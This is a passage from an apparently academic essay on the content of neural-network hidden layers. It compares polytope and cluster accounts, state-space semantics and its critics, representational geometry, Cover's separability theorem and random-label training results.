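That is more than the 0.368 bits from class 1. If this group were a candidate, the rule would select it, and the stray would again count as correct. The rule avoids this result only because the candidates are the classes in the training task, and the calculation cannot justify that restriction. A defender could say that the weights developed in response to errors about those classes, so the classes have a causal role that the made-up group lacks. This would bring Azhar's account closer to Shea's thesis that the circumstances of a network's development partly determine what its states represent.

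Another weakness of the rule is that it assigns content even in an untrained network. A network with random weights still has a readout, whose hyperplanes cut the hidden space into polytopes. Suppose three class-1 inputs and two class-2 inputs happen to land in one polytope, and the other five inputs land in a second. The mutual information is only 0.029 bits, but class 1 still makes the largest contribution for the first polytope, so the rule gives that polytope a content. Shea would say that the polytope carries a little information but represents nothing. Azhar's account could require a minimum number of bits, but the choice of minimum would then need a justification.

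### Separable categories that do not form clusters

The two accounts give different results when categories are separable but their points do not group by distance. For example, in the hidden layer of the ReLU network for XOR, the two category-0 points, (0, 0) and (2, 1), are √5 apart. The category-1 point, (1, 0), is 1 away from the first and √2 away from the second, so each category-0 point is closer to it than to the other category-0 point. Any method that groups the closest points first will join (0, 0) to (1, 0), which are from different categories, even though a straight line separates the categories.

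Shea could treat the three points as three clusters, since nothing in his account limits a category to one cluster. Their contents would be that neither input is on, that exactly one is on, and that both are on. This is a reasonable description of what the layer does, and it is hard to refute with only four possible inputs.

The reply fails for a larger example. Place ten points of one category at (0, 0), (1, 0) and so on up to (9, 0), and ten points of another category 0.5 directly above them. The line h2 = 0.25 separates the two rows. Each point is 0.5 from a member of the other category and at least 1 from any member of its own, so grouping by distance produces ten mixed pairs. To keep the categories apart, an investigator would need twenty clusters of one point each. A cluster of one training point provides little evidence of where a new input should land, so Shea's explanation of success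 on new inputs would no longer work.

A trained network may not arrange its points in rows like these, and we would have to measure how tightly real networks cluster their categories. But Bullinaria's reading network came close to this arrangement, since its hidden points for "pint" and "tint" lay near each other. Shea could say, perhaps correctly, that the cluster containing both words represents their similar spelling. But the readout's boundary between the two points, rather than their shared cluster, explains why the network pronounces the words differently.

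Clusters can also exist without linearly separable categories. Four tight clusters at the corners of a square are easy to find by distance, but if opposite corners share a label, as in XOR, no line separates the two categories. On Shea's account, each cluster can still have a content, but the network would need another layer to use those contents to classify correctly.

### Polytopes beyond the reach of inputs

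A polytope can enclose much more space than its inputs occupy. In the XOR network, the point (3, 0) lies well inside the category-1 polytope, because h1 − 2·h2 is 3 there and the boundary is at 0.5. But no input can produce this point, even if the inputs can take any values instead of just 0 and 1. Both hidden units depend only on the sum of the inputs, s. The hidden point is (s, 0) when s is between 0 and 1, and (s, s − 1) when s is greater than 1, so all the possible hidden points lie on one bent path.

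The polytope account nevertheless gives (3, 0) the content of category 1, because it assigns one content to the whole polytope. The cluster account gives the point no content unless it counts as part of a cluster. A defender of the polytope account can point out that the readout would output "category 1" if a researcher set the hidden units to 3 and 0 by hand, a fact about the network's mechanism that clusters do not capture. But how a readout would respond at a point is weaker evidence of content than how it responds to real inputs. The probabilities in Azhar's rule come entirely from the occupied part of the polytope, and the polytope account extends the result to the empty part without further evidence.

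The difference also matters for unusual inputs. Suppose the hidden layer maps a picture of a stranger's face to a point far from every training point but on the female side of the gender boundary. On Azhar's account, the hidden layer represents the face as female. On Shea's account, it may represent nothing about gender, in which case the output "female" is a guess. The polytope account fits the network's behaviour better because it assigns content whether or not the point is near a cluster. The cluster account gives a reason to put less trust in some outputs for points far from any cluster.

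### The objection from single activation patterns

A critic of both accounts can object that the vehicle of content should be the individual activation pattern, because a network never processes a cluster or a polytope. Each input produces one pattern, and the next layer multiplies the numbers in that pattern by its weights. A region is a set of possible patterns, nearly all of which are absent on any given occasion, so on this objection it cannot cause the output.

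Defenders can agree that the individual pattern causes the output but argue that an explanation must still mention what different patterns have in common. A vending machine weighs one coin at a time, but it accepts both worn and new coins because their weights all fall within a set range. Similarly, a network may give the same answer for fifty red spectra even though each produces a different hidden pattern. A property that all fifty patterns share explains why the answers agree, whereas the calculation for one spectrum explains only the answer for that spectrum.

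Shea's thesis identifies this property for clusters. The weights out of a layer are fixed after training, so any difference in the result must come from the layer's activation pattern. For two patterns h and h′, the sums at an output unit with weights w differ by w·(h − h′). In the XOR network, where the output weights are 1 and −2, two patterns 0.1 apart have sums that differ by at most about 0.22. Nearby patterns therefore give the next layer similar starting points.

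Shea goes further and treats closeness in a layer as equivalent to similar treatment by that layer. He accepts that the next layer may bring distant points together, as the XOR output unit does with the two category-0 points. The same unit separates (0, 0) from (1, 0), although they are closer together than the category-0 points are. Nearby patterns produce similar weighted sums, but a small difference can still put them on opposite sides of a boundary, and distant patterns can have the same sum.

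The reply therefore works better for polytopes. All the patterns in the category-1 polytope have a sum above the output unit's threshold, which is the property that turns the unit on. Clusters are more useful for explaining why new inputs are likely to get the right answer. In the vending machine, the range of accepted weights corresponds to a polytope. The machine accepts a particular coin because its weight falls within that range, and it will probably accept the next real coin because the weights of real coins cluster well inside the range.

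Neither account assigns content to differences within a cluster or polytope. A strong red and a red that is almost purple can fall in the same polytope, and perhaps in the same cluster. If they do, both accounts assign them the same content. Their hidden points still differ in position, and the purplish red's point may lie closer to the purples. If that difference in position represents a difference between the colours, clusters and polytopes cannot be the only vehicles of content in the layer.

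## The view that the arrangement of points matters

Suppose three small networks each classify inputs as red, purple or green, and each maps all inputs of the same colour to a single point in its hidden-layer space.

| Colour | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.1) |
| Purple | (0.4, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.5) |
| Green | (0.4, 0.5) | (0.3, 0.2, 0.9) | (0.1, 0.1) |

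In each network the points form a triangle, so a flat boundary can separate any colour from the other two. Each network also has one cluster per colour, and a suitable readout would give each colour its own polytope. But red lies closer to purple than to green in A and B, as most people would expect, and closer to green in C. A list of regions or clusters leaves out this difference.

Some philosophers hold that a hidden layer's activations are representations because of the arrangement of its points. On their view, a hidden layer represents colours because the distances between its points correspond to the relations between the colours. Researchers call this pattern of distances the layer's representational geometry.

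### Churchland's state-space semantics

The best-known version of this view is the philosopher Paul Churchland's state-space semantics ("state space" is another term for activation space). Its central idea is that things with similar meanings have nearby points. Laakso and Cottrell (2012), in *Churchland on Connectionism*, trace his standing as connectionism's ambassador to philosophy to a paper he published in 1986.

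In Churchland's sketch of a space for faces, each axis stands for a property that affects how alike two faces look, such as nose width, and each face has a position on every axis. Faces that look alike are therefore close together. The sketch has three axes, but Churchland thought people's real coding space for faces probably has at least twenty.

Churchland also gave a special role to prototypes, the activation patterns typical of a category. According to *チャーチランドの神経計算論的理論観*, a Japanese article on his view of scientific theories, he held that to understand something is to activate the right prototype in a well-trained network. Someone who sees a string sticking out of a bush and recognises it as a mouse's tail has activated the mouse prototype. A space with several prototypes amounts to a conceptual framework for a family of categories, such as faces, musical instruments or heavenly bodies.

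An input can be nearer to a prototype or further from it, whereas it is simply inside or outside a region. Laakso and Cottrell count this in the view's favour, because people treat some members of a category as more typical than others. They add that different people largely agree about which things are similar, and that people identify a word faster after seeing another with a related meaning. Shea accepts that networks can show typicality effects but explains them without prototypes, and he denies that prototype structure determines content even where it exists.

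### Fodor and Lepore's objection

In 1992 the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that Churchland had no way to compare two people's spaces. On his view, two concepts are similar if they occupy similar positions in the same space. But two spaces are the same only if their axes stand for the same properties. To decide whether they do, we must already know when two meanings are the same, which is the problem the theory was meant to avoid.

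Network A has two hidden units and network B has three, so no point in B has the coordinates (0.1, 0.1). Networks A and C have the same number of hidden units, but the first unit may not have the same function in both.

Fodor and Lepore also argued that the theory leads to semantic holism, on which the content of each of a person's thoughts depends on the content of all the others. What someone means by "dog" would then depend on what they mean by "lightbulb". If any difference between two people's thoughts changes what all their thoughts mean, and nobody can measure by how much, it is hard to see how people communicate or learn a language. Laakso and Cottrell accept that a point's meaning depends on its relations to other points, but they hold that we can compare those relations across spaces.

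### Comparing distances instead of axes

Laakso and Cottrell's method ignores the axes. An investigator gives two trained networks the same inputs, records the hidden point for each input, and calculates the straight-line distance between every pair of points within each network. With m inputs there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the 627 colour samples give 196,251 distances per network. The investigator then correlates the two lists of distances. A correlation of 1 means the distances in one network rise exactly in step with those in the other.

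For the three small networks, the lists are short:

| Pair | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and purple | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Purple and green | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Red and green | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Every distance in B is twice the corresponding distance in A, so the correlation between A and B is 1, even though B has an extra unit. The correlation between A and C is −1. Shifting, rotating or reflecting a whole set of points, or reordering the hidden units, leaves the distances unchanged. Scaling all the distances in a set by the same amount doesn't change the correlation.

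Tree diagrams like those Sejnowski and Rosenberg drew for NETtalk also ignore the axes, but an investigator can compare two trees only by eye. In a later version of the test, which Shea describes, Laakso and Cottrell ranked the pairs of points from closest to most distant and compared the rankings. This version is more lenient because it compares only the order, so distances of 1, 2 and 3 perfectly match distances of 1, 2 and 30.

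A full list of distances contains more information than a partition into categories. It fixes the shape of the set of points, so it determines whether a hyperplane can divide any two groups of them. Separability does not determine the distances, as A and C show. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* makes a related point about linear decoders, which read a category off a weighted sum of activations. A decoder reveals the geometry along only one direction, while the distances capture what any such decoder could find, provided the space is first rescaled to make the noise equal in all directions. The correlation between two lists is much less informative than the lists, since a few points could cross a boundary without much effect on a correlation over 196,251 pairs.

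### Results for the colour networks

Laakso and Cottrell wanted to know whether networks with different "sensory systems" would arrange colours alike, so they encoded the samples in four ways. The real encoding used 12 light readings as decimals, and the binary encoding turned each reading into eight binary digits. The Gaussian encoding spread each reading over five units, with the units closest to its value most active. The sequential encoding numbered the samples from 001 to 627 and gave the network those three digits instead of any light readings.

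They trained five networks on each encoding. Among networks with the same encoding, every correlation between hidden layers was above 0.87. Across the real, binary and Gaussian encodings, every correlation was above 0.8. Correlations between these networks and the sequential ones were somewhat lower.

The second experiment used only the real encoding and a variant of the sequential one. Networks with three to ten hidden units had very similar geometries when they shared an encoding.

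| Comparison | Real encoding | Sequential encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers of networks with different numbers of units | 0.934 | 0.934 |
| Hidden layers and their own inputs | 0.232 | 0.333 |
| Hidden layers of ten networks with five units each | 0.929 | 0.944 |

The low correlations with the inputs show that the hidden layers did not simply copy the geometry of the data. This is good evidence that networks with the same encoding reach similar arrangements regardless of their starting weights or size.

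The evidence about different encodings is weaker. The distances among the real inputs and those among the Gaussian inputs had a correlation of nearly 1 before any training, so similar hidden layers are to be expected. The distances among the binary inputs had a correlation of about 0.6 with both, so training could explain some of the convergence between their hidden layers. The sequential encoding is the hardest test because its input distances were almost unrelated to the others. In the second experiment, the correlation between hidden layers trained on the real and sequential encodings was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell think shorter training is the most likely reason.

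The sequential networks could learn the task only because the database listed the samples by colour, with 115 reds first and then 120 yellows. A sample's number was therefore a clue to its colour, but an awkward one, because sample 245 is as close to sample 345 as to sample 244. In each case one digit differs by one step.

A high correlation can also come mostly from the division into colours, and not from how the colours are arranged. Suppose that in two networks each colour's points coincide, and that distances between colours average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. About a fifth of all pairs share a colour and have a distance of 0. Even if the distances between different colours are completely unrelated in the two networks, the correlation over all pairs is

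0.16 / (0.16 + 0.032) ≈ 0.83

Here 0.16 is the variance due to whether a pair shares a colour, and 0.032 is the variance due to the differing distances between colours. Real networks don't collapse each colour to a point, so this does not show that Laakso and Cottrell's figures arose this way. But a correlation above 0.8 is not enough to show that two networks agree that red is closer to purple than to green. An investigator would have to compare the distances between colours on their own to find that out.

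### Whether similar distances mean similar content

Churchland welcomed these results as a decisive answer to his critics. In 1998 he also changed his account of content. He had tied a point's content to its position on the axes, but now tied it to its position relative to the other contentful points, together with its causal relations to stable features of the environment.

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that Churchland had confused two kinds of space. Each axis of a neural space measures how active one neuron is, while each axis of a semantic space measures how far a person takes something to have a particular property. Fodor and Lepore's question was how people with different beliefs could have similar concepts. Laakso and Cottrell's method addresses the different question of how two creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain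 states. Fodor and Lepore denied that it answers even that, because the same neurons can do a different job in a larger brain.

They illustrate the question with rocks. One person thinks of rocks only as hard or soft, black or white, and heavy or light. Another agrees on all this but also thinks rocks are more animate than turtles. The first person's space fits inside the second's, yet it seems wrong to conclude that the two people have similar concepts of a rock.

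Shea believes Fodor and Lepore still assume that each hidden unit is a semantic axis, so that adding a unit must add a property. If clusters carry the content, the number of units is irrelevant. This answers the complaint about mismatched axes, but it does not show that distances alone determine content, and Fodor and Lepore are right to doubt that they do. The triangle in network A would fit three tastes just as well as three colours. Laakso and Cottrell's method avoids this ambiguity only because the investigator labels each point with the input that produced it.

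Churchland's causal condition supplies the missing link to colours. But Fodor and Lepore ask why a state's position among the other states matters as well, if causal relations to red things can give the state its content.

Shea thinks the arrangement of points doesn't matter to content, or at least not directly. He uses distances to find the clusters, but doesn't treat a cluster's relations to other clusters as part of its content, so the red clusters in A and C both represent red even though the correlation between the two networks is −1. He therefore regards a high score on Laakso and Cottrell's test as sufficient for similar content only in networks trained to give the same answers to the same samples, but not as necessary. He can also accept the philosopher Francisco Calvo Garzón's objection that networks trained on different samples, or on the same samples in a different order, would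 almost certainly arrange their points differently. On Shea's account, those networks could still share contents.

The disagreement partly depends on what content is supposed to explain. Shea's clusters are enough to explain why A and C both answer "red" to red inputs. But suppose noise disturbs the hidden activations and the boundaries run midway between the points. A will then tend to mistake red for purple, and C for green. The arrangement of the clusters explains this difference, but having a red cluster does not.

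Fodor and Lepore object more generally that similarity of content cannot replace sameness of content. Manufacturers make zircons to resemble diamonds, but someone who wants a diamond may not want a zircon. Things are always similar in some respect, and an explanation of behaviour has to specify which respect matters, which a single correlation does not do. Shea agrees that similar contents make no sense unless identical contents are possible, but he points out that Laakso and Cottrell's test allows for identity, when the score is exactly 1.

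### Structural resemblance

O'Brien and Opie explain why an arrangement of points might represent anything. They begin with first-order resemblance, in which a vehicle shares a physical property with the thing it represents, as a paint sample shares the colour of a wall. Brains cannot generally represent things this way, since brain tissue doesn't turn red when someone sees a tomato.

In second-order resemblance, relations among the vehicles match relations among the things they represent. The height of the mercury in a thermometer represents temperature because the column is taller when the air is warmer, although a column of mercury is nothing like warmth. O'Brien and Opie call this kind of resemblance structural when the matching relations among the vehicles are physical. Structural resemblance need only preserve some of the relations.

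Hidden activation patterns fit this description. Each pattern is a physical state of the network, and the distance between two points measures how much two of these states differ. O'Brien and Opie hold that in the colour network these differences correspond to differences among the spectra. We can treat the patterns as representations because of this correspondence, which a division into five regions alone would omit.

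### The argument from connection weights

O'Brien and Opie think structural resemblance in the hidden layer is only part of the explanation. They define a computation as a causal process whose course depends on the contents of the representations involved. They objected to the conventional view on the grounds that the input weights produce the hidden patterns. By their definition, these patterns cannot make the step that produces them a computation.

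Connectionists often reply that the weights are representations too, because they store what the network has learned. O'Brien and Opie consider this promising but unsupported. The philosopher William Ramsey argued in 1997 that a network's know-how is spread over all its weights, so no single weight encodes a command or governs a step. He concluded that there is no benefit in calling the weights representations. To answer him, O'Brien and Opie looked for a structural resemblance between the weights and the task.

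O'Brien and Opie compared 20 colour networks and found no overall correlation between their weights. They inferred that networks so different from one another could hardly all have a simple relation to the same task.

They then considered each hidden unit's incoming weights as a group, which they call a fan-in. The networks had 61 inputs, so a fan-in is a list of 61 numbers that can be plotted against wavelength like a spectrum. O'Brien and Opie trained a series of networks with three hidden units on about 25 spectra each of red, green and blue. In a typical network, one fan-in was shaped much like the average red spectrum, another like the average green and the third like the average blue.

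O'Brien and Opie describe a hidden unit's weighted sum as a measure of how well the input matches the unit's incoming weights, so each unit acts as a filter for spectra of a certain shape. On this account, the resemblance between weights and spectra would help produce the hidden-layer activation patterns, as their definition of computation requires.

The sum depends on a spectrum's brightness as well as its shape. For example, a unit might receive readings at short, middle and long wavelengths and have a fan-in of (1, 1, 4). A dim red spectrum of (0.1, 0.1, 0.4) has the same shape as the fan-in and gives a sum of 1.8. A bright green spectrum of (0.4, 0.9, 0.4) has a different shape but gives 2.9. The sum reliably shows how closely a spectrum's shape matches the fan-in only if the input spectra are about equally bright. Otherwise the network must combine several units to correct for brightness.

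The learning rule also makes it likely that fan-ins will somewhat resemble the training spectra. Each step of backpropagation changes a fan-in by a multiple of the current input, so the final fan-in equals its random starting values plus a mixture of training spectra, some added and some subtracted. A fan-in that has moved far from its start will look like such a mixture. It is more informative that each mixture was close to the average spectrum of a single colour. But these networks had three colours and three hidden units, which allowed one unit per colour. Five colours cannot each have their own unit when there are only three, so the result may not carry over to the original task.

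Some networks succeed without any such match. One network detects symmetrical strings of six digits. The average symmetrical string has 0.5 in every position, and so does the average asymmetrical one. The weights into each hidden unit don't match this flat pattern, because those on one side of the middle are the negatives of those on the other. O'Brien and Opie could say that the weights resemble the task in another way, because the mirror-image pattern of the weights corresponds to the symmetry the network detects. That is plausible, but it requires a new kind of resemblance for the new task.

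### Whether the network uses the resemblance

O'Brien and Opie call resemblance "a fairly unconstrained relationship", and critics can use this against them. The distances in network A are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, which are proportional to the distances between three towns 30, 40 and 50 kilometres apart, but nobody would say that the network represents the towns. Matches between two sets of relations are easy to find, so we can learn little about content from one unless the network's behaviour depends on it.

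If position along each of the two rows of ten points from the discussion of clusters exactly matched the lightness of a colour, the hidden layer would structurally resemble the range of lightness. But a readout that responds only to which row a point is in would not use this resemblance. Laakso and Cottrell's test would still give most weight to differences in position along the rows, because they account for the largest distances between points.

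Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that researchers can draw incorrect conclusions about mechanism when they compare complex systems by the pattern of distances between points in each. There are now many rival measures of similarity between systems, and The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* lists as an open question how to use them to understand mechanism.

The case that the network uses the arrangement of points is stronger for the colour network than for the example of the two rows. The colour network's five output units can respond along several directions in a three-dimensional space, so moving a red point towards the purples may raise the activity of the purple unit even when the red unit is still the most active. This change can affect later processing if another network or a motor system receives the graded outputs, but not if later processing uses only the winning colour.

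Shea suggests accounting for this with what he calls processing topography analysis. An investigator makes small changes around each point in the hidden space and records how much the next layer's response changes. A short distance matters a great deal where the response changes sharply, while even a long distance may not matter where it hardly changes. Laakso and Cottrell's measure, by contrast, treats equal distances alike wherever they occur. Shea proposes splitting clusters that lie across a sharp change and merging those with no such change between them, provided the resulting clusters have reasonably simple contents. This would bring his clusters closer to Azhar's polytopes, since both would depend partly on how the next layer responds.

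## How easily separability arises without learning

Planes separate the colours cleanly in O'Brien and Opie's plots of trained colour networks, but training may not be the reason. Two groups of points can be linearly separable by chance, or because the space has so many dimensions that a hyperplane could separate almost any two groups. To judge how much training contributes, we need to know how often separable groups arise without it.

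### Cover's theorem

A dichotomy is one way of splitting a set of points into two labelled groups. P points have 2^P dichotomies, because each point can go into either group. Cover's theorem, which takes its name from a 1965 paper by Thomas Cover, gives the number of dichotomies that hyperplanes through the origin can separate. In N dimensions this number is

C(P, N) = 2 × [binom(P−1, 0) + binom(P−1, 1) + … + binom(P−1, N−1)]

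where binom(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n, and is 0 when k is larger than n.

The count is the same wherever the points lie, as long as they are in general position, which means that within any group of N or fewer, no point is a weighted sum of the others. In *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, Cover and Efron trace the result to the nineteenth-century mathematician Schläfli, who counted the regions into which hyperplanes divide a space.

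Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding one point at a time. Take a separable dichotomy of the existing points. If one of its separating hyperplanes passes through the new point, a tiny shift can put that point on either side, so the old dichotomy produces two new ones. If none does, it produces only one. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(P, N−1) of the old dichotomies produce two. Therefore

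C(P+1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N−1)

A bias lets a unit use hyperplanes that don't pass through the origin. If we give every point an extra coordinate equal to 1, the bias becomes the weight on that coordinate. The bias adds one dimension, so N is the number of units feeding the readout plus one.

For points in a plane, N is 3. If three points don't lie on one line, a line can separate each of their 8 dichotomies, and for 6 of these the line can also pass through a given fourth point. Four points therefore have 8 + 6 = 14 separable dichotomies out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the two inseparable dichotomies are XOR and its reverse. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, the two inseparable dichotomies are those that put the inner point alone in a group.

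When P = 2N, exactly half of the dichotomies are separable, because the sum covers the first half of a symmetric row of binomial coefficients. The larger N is, the more abruptly the share of separable dichotomies falls around P = 2N. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, concludes that a linear unit has a capacity of two patterns per weight. Later researchers extended this idea from single points to whole categories and called it manifold capacity.

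| Weights, including the bias (N) | Share separable at P = 1.8N | Share separable at P = 2N | Share separable at P = 2.2N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64% | 50% | 38% |
| 50 | 86% | 50% | 17% |
| 500 | 99.96% | 50% | 0.1% |

### Small and large hidden layers

The colour network has three hidden units, so N is 4 including the bias. For 523 spectra in general position, the formula gives 47,413,088 separable dichotomies out of about 2.7 × 10^157. A random labelling therefore has a less than 2 in 10^150 chance of being separable, so the planes in O'Brien and Opie's plots can't have arisen by chance.

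This doesn't show that training was necessary, because similar spectra usually have the same colour name, and even random weights map similar spectra to nearby hidden points. To find out what training added, one would have to plot the hidden points of the same three-unit networks before training and see how well planes separate the colours.

For a layer of 4,096 units, N is 4,097, counting the bias. When P is no larger than N, the sum includes every binomial coefficient in the row, so C(P, N) equals 2^P. Every labelling of up to 4,097 points in general position is therefore separable, as are half the labellings of 8,194 such points. The face-recognition network that Townsend describes had 4,096 inputs, so a single linear unit could in principle have divided up to 4,097 raw training pictures into two groups in any way. It would therefore be unsurprising if the hidden layer of such a network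 separated its training categories.

Real activation points may not be in general position, which can reduce the number of separable labellings. If 1,000 points in a 4,096-unit layer all lie in a flat 50-dimensional slice, N is 51, and almost no random labelling of them is separable. Points that coincide can't be separated if their labels differ. The number of units therefore gives only an upper limit on how easily separability arises.

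### Random layers

A hidden layer can also make categories separable when they were not separable in the input, as the XOR networks showed. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* that multiplying by weights and adding biases cannot do this alone. As long as that step keeps distinct points distinct, it does not change whether the categories are linearly separable, so any gain must come from the activation function.

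The activation function alone is not enough either. *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (2025) uses the example of two lines that cross at the origin, one through (1, 1) and the other through (−1, 1). No hyperplane separates them. Applying ReLU directly to the coordinates leaves (1, 1) where it is but moves (−2, 2) to (0, 2) and (2, −2) to (2, 0). The midpoint of those two points is (1, 1), so the categories still overlap. Weights and ReLU together solve the problem:

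h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(−x1 − x2)

The sum h1 + h2 is 0 on the second line and positive on the first, except at the origin, where the lines cross. A hyperplane can therefore separate the first line's points from the second's in any finite sample that excludes the origin.

These weights are hand-picked, but random weights also work if there are enough units. *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* (Dirksen, Genzel and colleagues, 2021) proves that two sufficiently wide ReLU layers with random weights and biases will, with high probability, make any two bounded sets of inputs linearly separable, however intertwined the sets are, as long as there is a gap between them. *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable* (2022) proves that one random layer can do this if it is wide enough.

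The width that guarantees separability can be very large. In Dirksen and colleagues' result for finite sets, the first layer's width grows with the logarithm of the number of points, but the second layer's width grows as a power of that number, and the power rises as the gap between the sets narrows. For arbitrary infinite sets, the second layer may need a width exponential in the number of input dimensions, though it can be much narrower if the data lie in a few low-dimensional subspaces. These widths are sufficient, but Dirksen and colleagues expect that smaller layers would often work.

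The result for finite sets holds for any labelling, including an arbitrary one. The kind of random layer that makes pictures of cats separable from pictures of dogs would probably also make pictures taken on odd dates separable from those taken on even dates. The separability of cats and dogs in such a layer therefore gives no reason to think that the layer has anything to do with cats or dogs.

### Networks that fit random labels

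In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether trained networks depend on a real connection between inputs and labels. They used CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained several standard networks without changing the training settings. The results below are for networks trained without regularisation, which refers to techniques meant to stop a network from fitting chance patterns in its training data.

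| Network | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100.0% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 100.0% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |

With random labels, the networks learned nearly all the training answers but did no better than chance on the test images. Training took longer than with true labels by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% accuracy on the training images with random labels and 0.1% on the test images. Networks also fitted the CIFAR10 labels when Zhang and colleagues replaced the images with random noise.

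The proof that correct classification implies linear separability between every pair of categories also applies to random categories. The last hidden layer of the small Inception network therefore separated ten groups of images, even though the images had been assigned to them at random.

Training must have produced this separability by moving the points to fit the labels. In the network with three hidden layers of 512 units, N is 513 with the bias, so the half-way point, 2N, is 1,026 points. Any two of the random classes together contained about 10,000 images. If a layer had arranged those images without regard to the labels, and the points were in general position, almost certainly no hyperplane would have divided the two classes. Training can therefore produce separability that is useless for classifying new images.

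Zhang and colleagues also prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n distinct points in d dimensions. Their construction projects all the points onto one line and gives each of n hidden units a threshold just below one of the projected points. For three points at positions 1, 2 and 3, with thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the hidden activations are:

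| Position | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Only unit 1 responds to the first point, so its output weight must be 2. The second point then requires a weight of −8 for unit 2, and the third a weight of 16 for unit 3. Changing the required outputs would change the output weights but not the hidden layer, whose weights and thresholds depend only on the inputs. The same hidden layer therefore makes all eight dichotomies of the three points separable. For the 50,000 CIFAR10 images, which Zhang and colleagues cropped to 2,352 numbers each, the construction needs 102,352 weights, while the small Inception network had about 1.65 million.

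Researchers still disagree about why such networks generalise, which means giving correct answers on new inputs. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) uses the random labels to rule out one simple explanation, that the networks can express only simple rules. Such a limit would prevent them from fitting random labels, so their error would be high in training as well as on new images. They do fit the labels, so such a limit cannot explain their success with true labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that useful guarantees about new inputs must draw on further facts, such as the size of the weights, the geometry of the data or the bias of the training procedure towards certain solutions.

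Networks trained on random labels may still learn something about the images. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), researchers trained networks on randomly labelled images and then on fresh ones. The first round of training sometimes helped with the later task and sometimes hurt, and the paper attributes the harm to specialisation in the later layers. Measuring the separability of the random categories would not reveal either effect.

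Separability in the last hidden layer helps to explain a network's answers on its training set, whatever the labels. But in the random-label experiments, the small Inception network separated its training categories with both true and random labels, and it classified 86% of new images correctly after training on true labels and 10% after training on random ones. Separability of the training points therefore cannot explain the difference in accuracy on new images.

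### Clusters without training

Clusters can also appear without training, although they would seem a safer basis for a vehicle of content because most ways of separating points do not produce them. Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, examined recurrent networks, which feed their hidden activations back in along with the next input, so each hidden point depends on the whole sequence so far.

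Cleeremans and colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict the next letter in strings that follow the Reber grammar, a small set of rules that psychologists use to study learning. The network's hidden points formed clusters, which they credited to the training. Kolen ran an untrained network with two hidden units and random weights on all the grammar's strings of up to eight letters. Its hidden points clustered by the last two letters. Those letters determine a string's place in the grammar, so the clusters also matched the grammar.

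The cause is that each step shrinks the distances between hidden points, so the effect of older letters fades. Suppose a network has one hidden unit with activation s between 0 and 1. An "a" changes s to 0.4s, and a "b" changes it to 0.4s + 0.6. Whatever came before, s lies between 0 and 0.4 after an "a" and between 0.6 and 1 after a "b". The last two letters narrow it down further:

| Last two letters | Range of s |
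|---|---|
| aa | 0 to 0.16 |
| ba | 0.24 to 0.40 |
| ab | 0.60 to 0.76 |
| bb | 0.84 to 1 |

The gaps between these ranges would make four clear clusters, even though the network has learned nothing. Kolen adds that someone could always construct an output function that gives a random network's clusters the correct labels. A trained network's success may therefore be due more to its output function than to how it arranges its hidden points.

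Kolen grants that cluster analysis may be justified for feedforward networks, which don't have this repeated shrinking. The criticism also doesn't undermine Shea's main example, since NETtalk's hidden layer had no relevant clusters before training. Kolen's result is still a good reason to check whether clusters exist before training.

Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, concludes that clusters of hidden points primarily reveal the statistics of the training material rather than anything about the network. Jeffrey Elman had trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in English sentences, and its hidden points fell into groups that matched grammatical categories and kinds of meaning. Finch and Chater obtained very similar groups without a neural network. They counted how often each common word in text from electronic discussion groups appeared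 one or two places before or after other words, then grouped words with similar counts.

That goes too far, because a network's hidden points can reflect those statistics only if the network picks them up, and some networks might not. But Thornton is right that finding familiar categories in a hidden layer doesn't show that the network created them. An investigator should also look for the categories in the inputs, as Laakso and Cottrell did for colours. Thornton notes that Finch and Chater's evidence covers only one domain and bears directly on only one type of network.

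### New inputs and the size of the margin

Cover's 1964 report also asks how far a separable training set settles the classification of a new point. He calls a new point ambiguous if one hyperplane that separates the training points puts it in the first group, while another puts it in the second. If all separable dichotomies are equally likely, and the new point is also in general position, the probability that it is ambiguous is

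C(P, N−1) / C(P, N)

The probability that separable training points leave a new point's category undetermined is 8/14, or 57%, for four points in a plane. For 523 spectra and three hidden units it is only 0.6%, because so many points leave little room to move the separating plane. For 4,097 pictures and 4,096 units it is almost exactly 1. In high-dimensional spaces the probability stays close to 1 until there are about two training points per weight, then falls slowly, to a third at four points per weight and a ninth at ten. Separable training points are therefore much better evidence about new inputs in a small hidden layer than in a large one.

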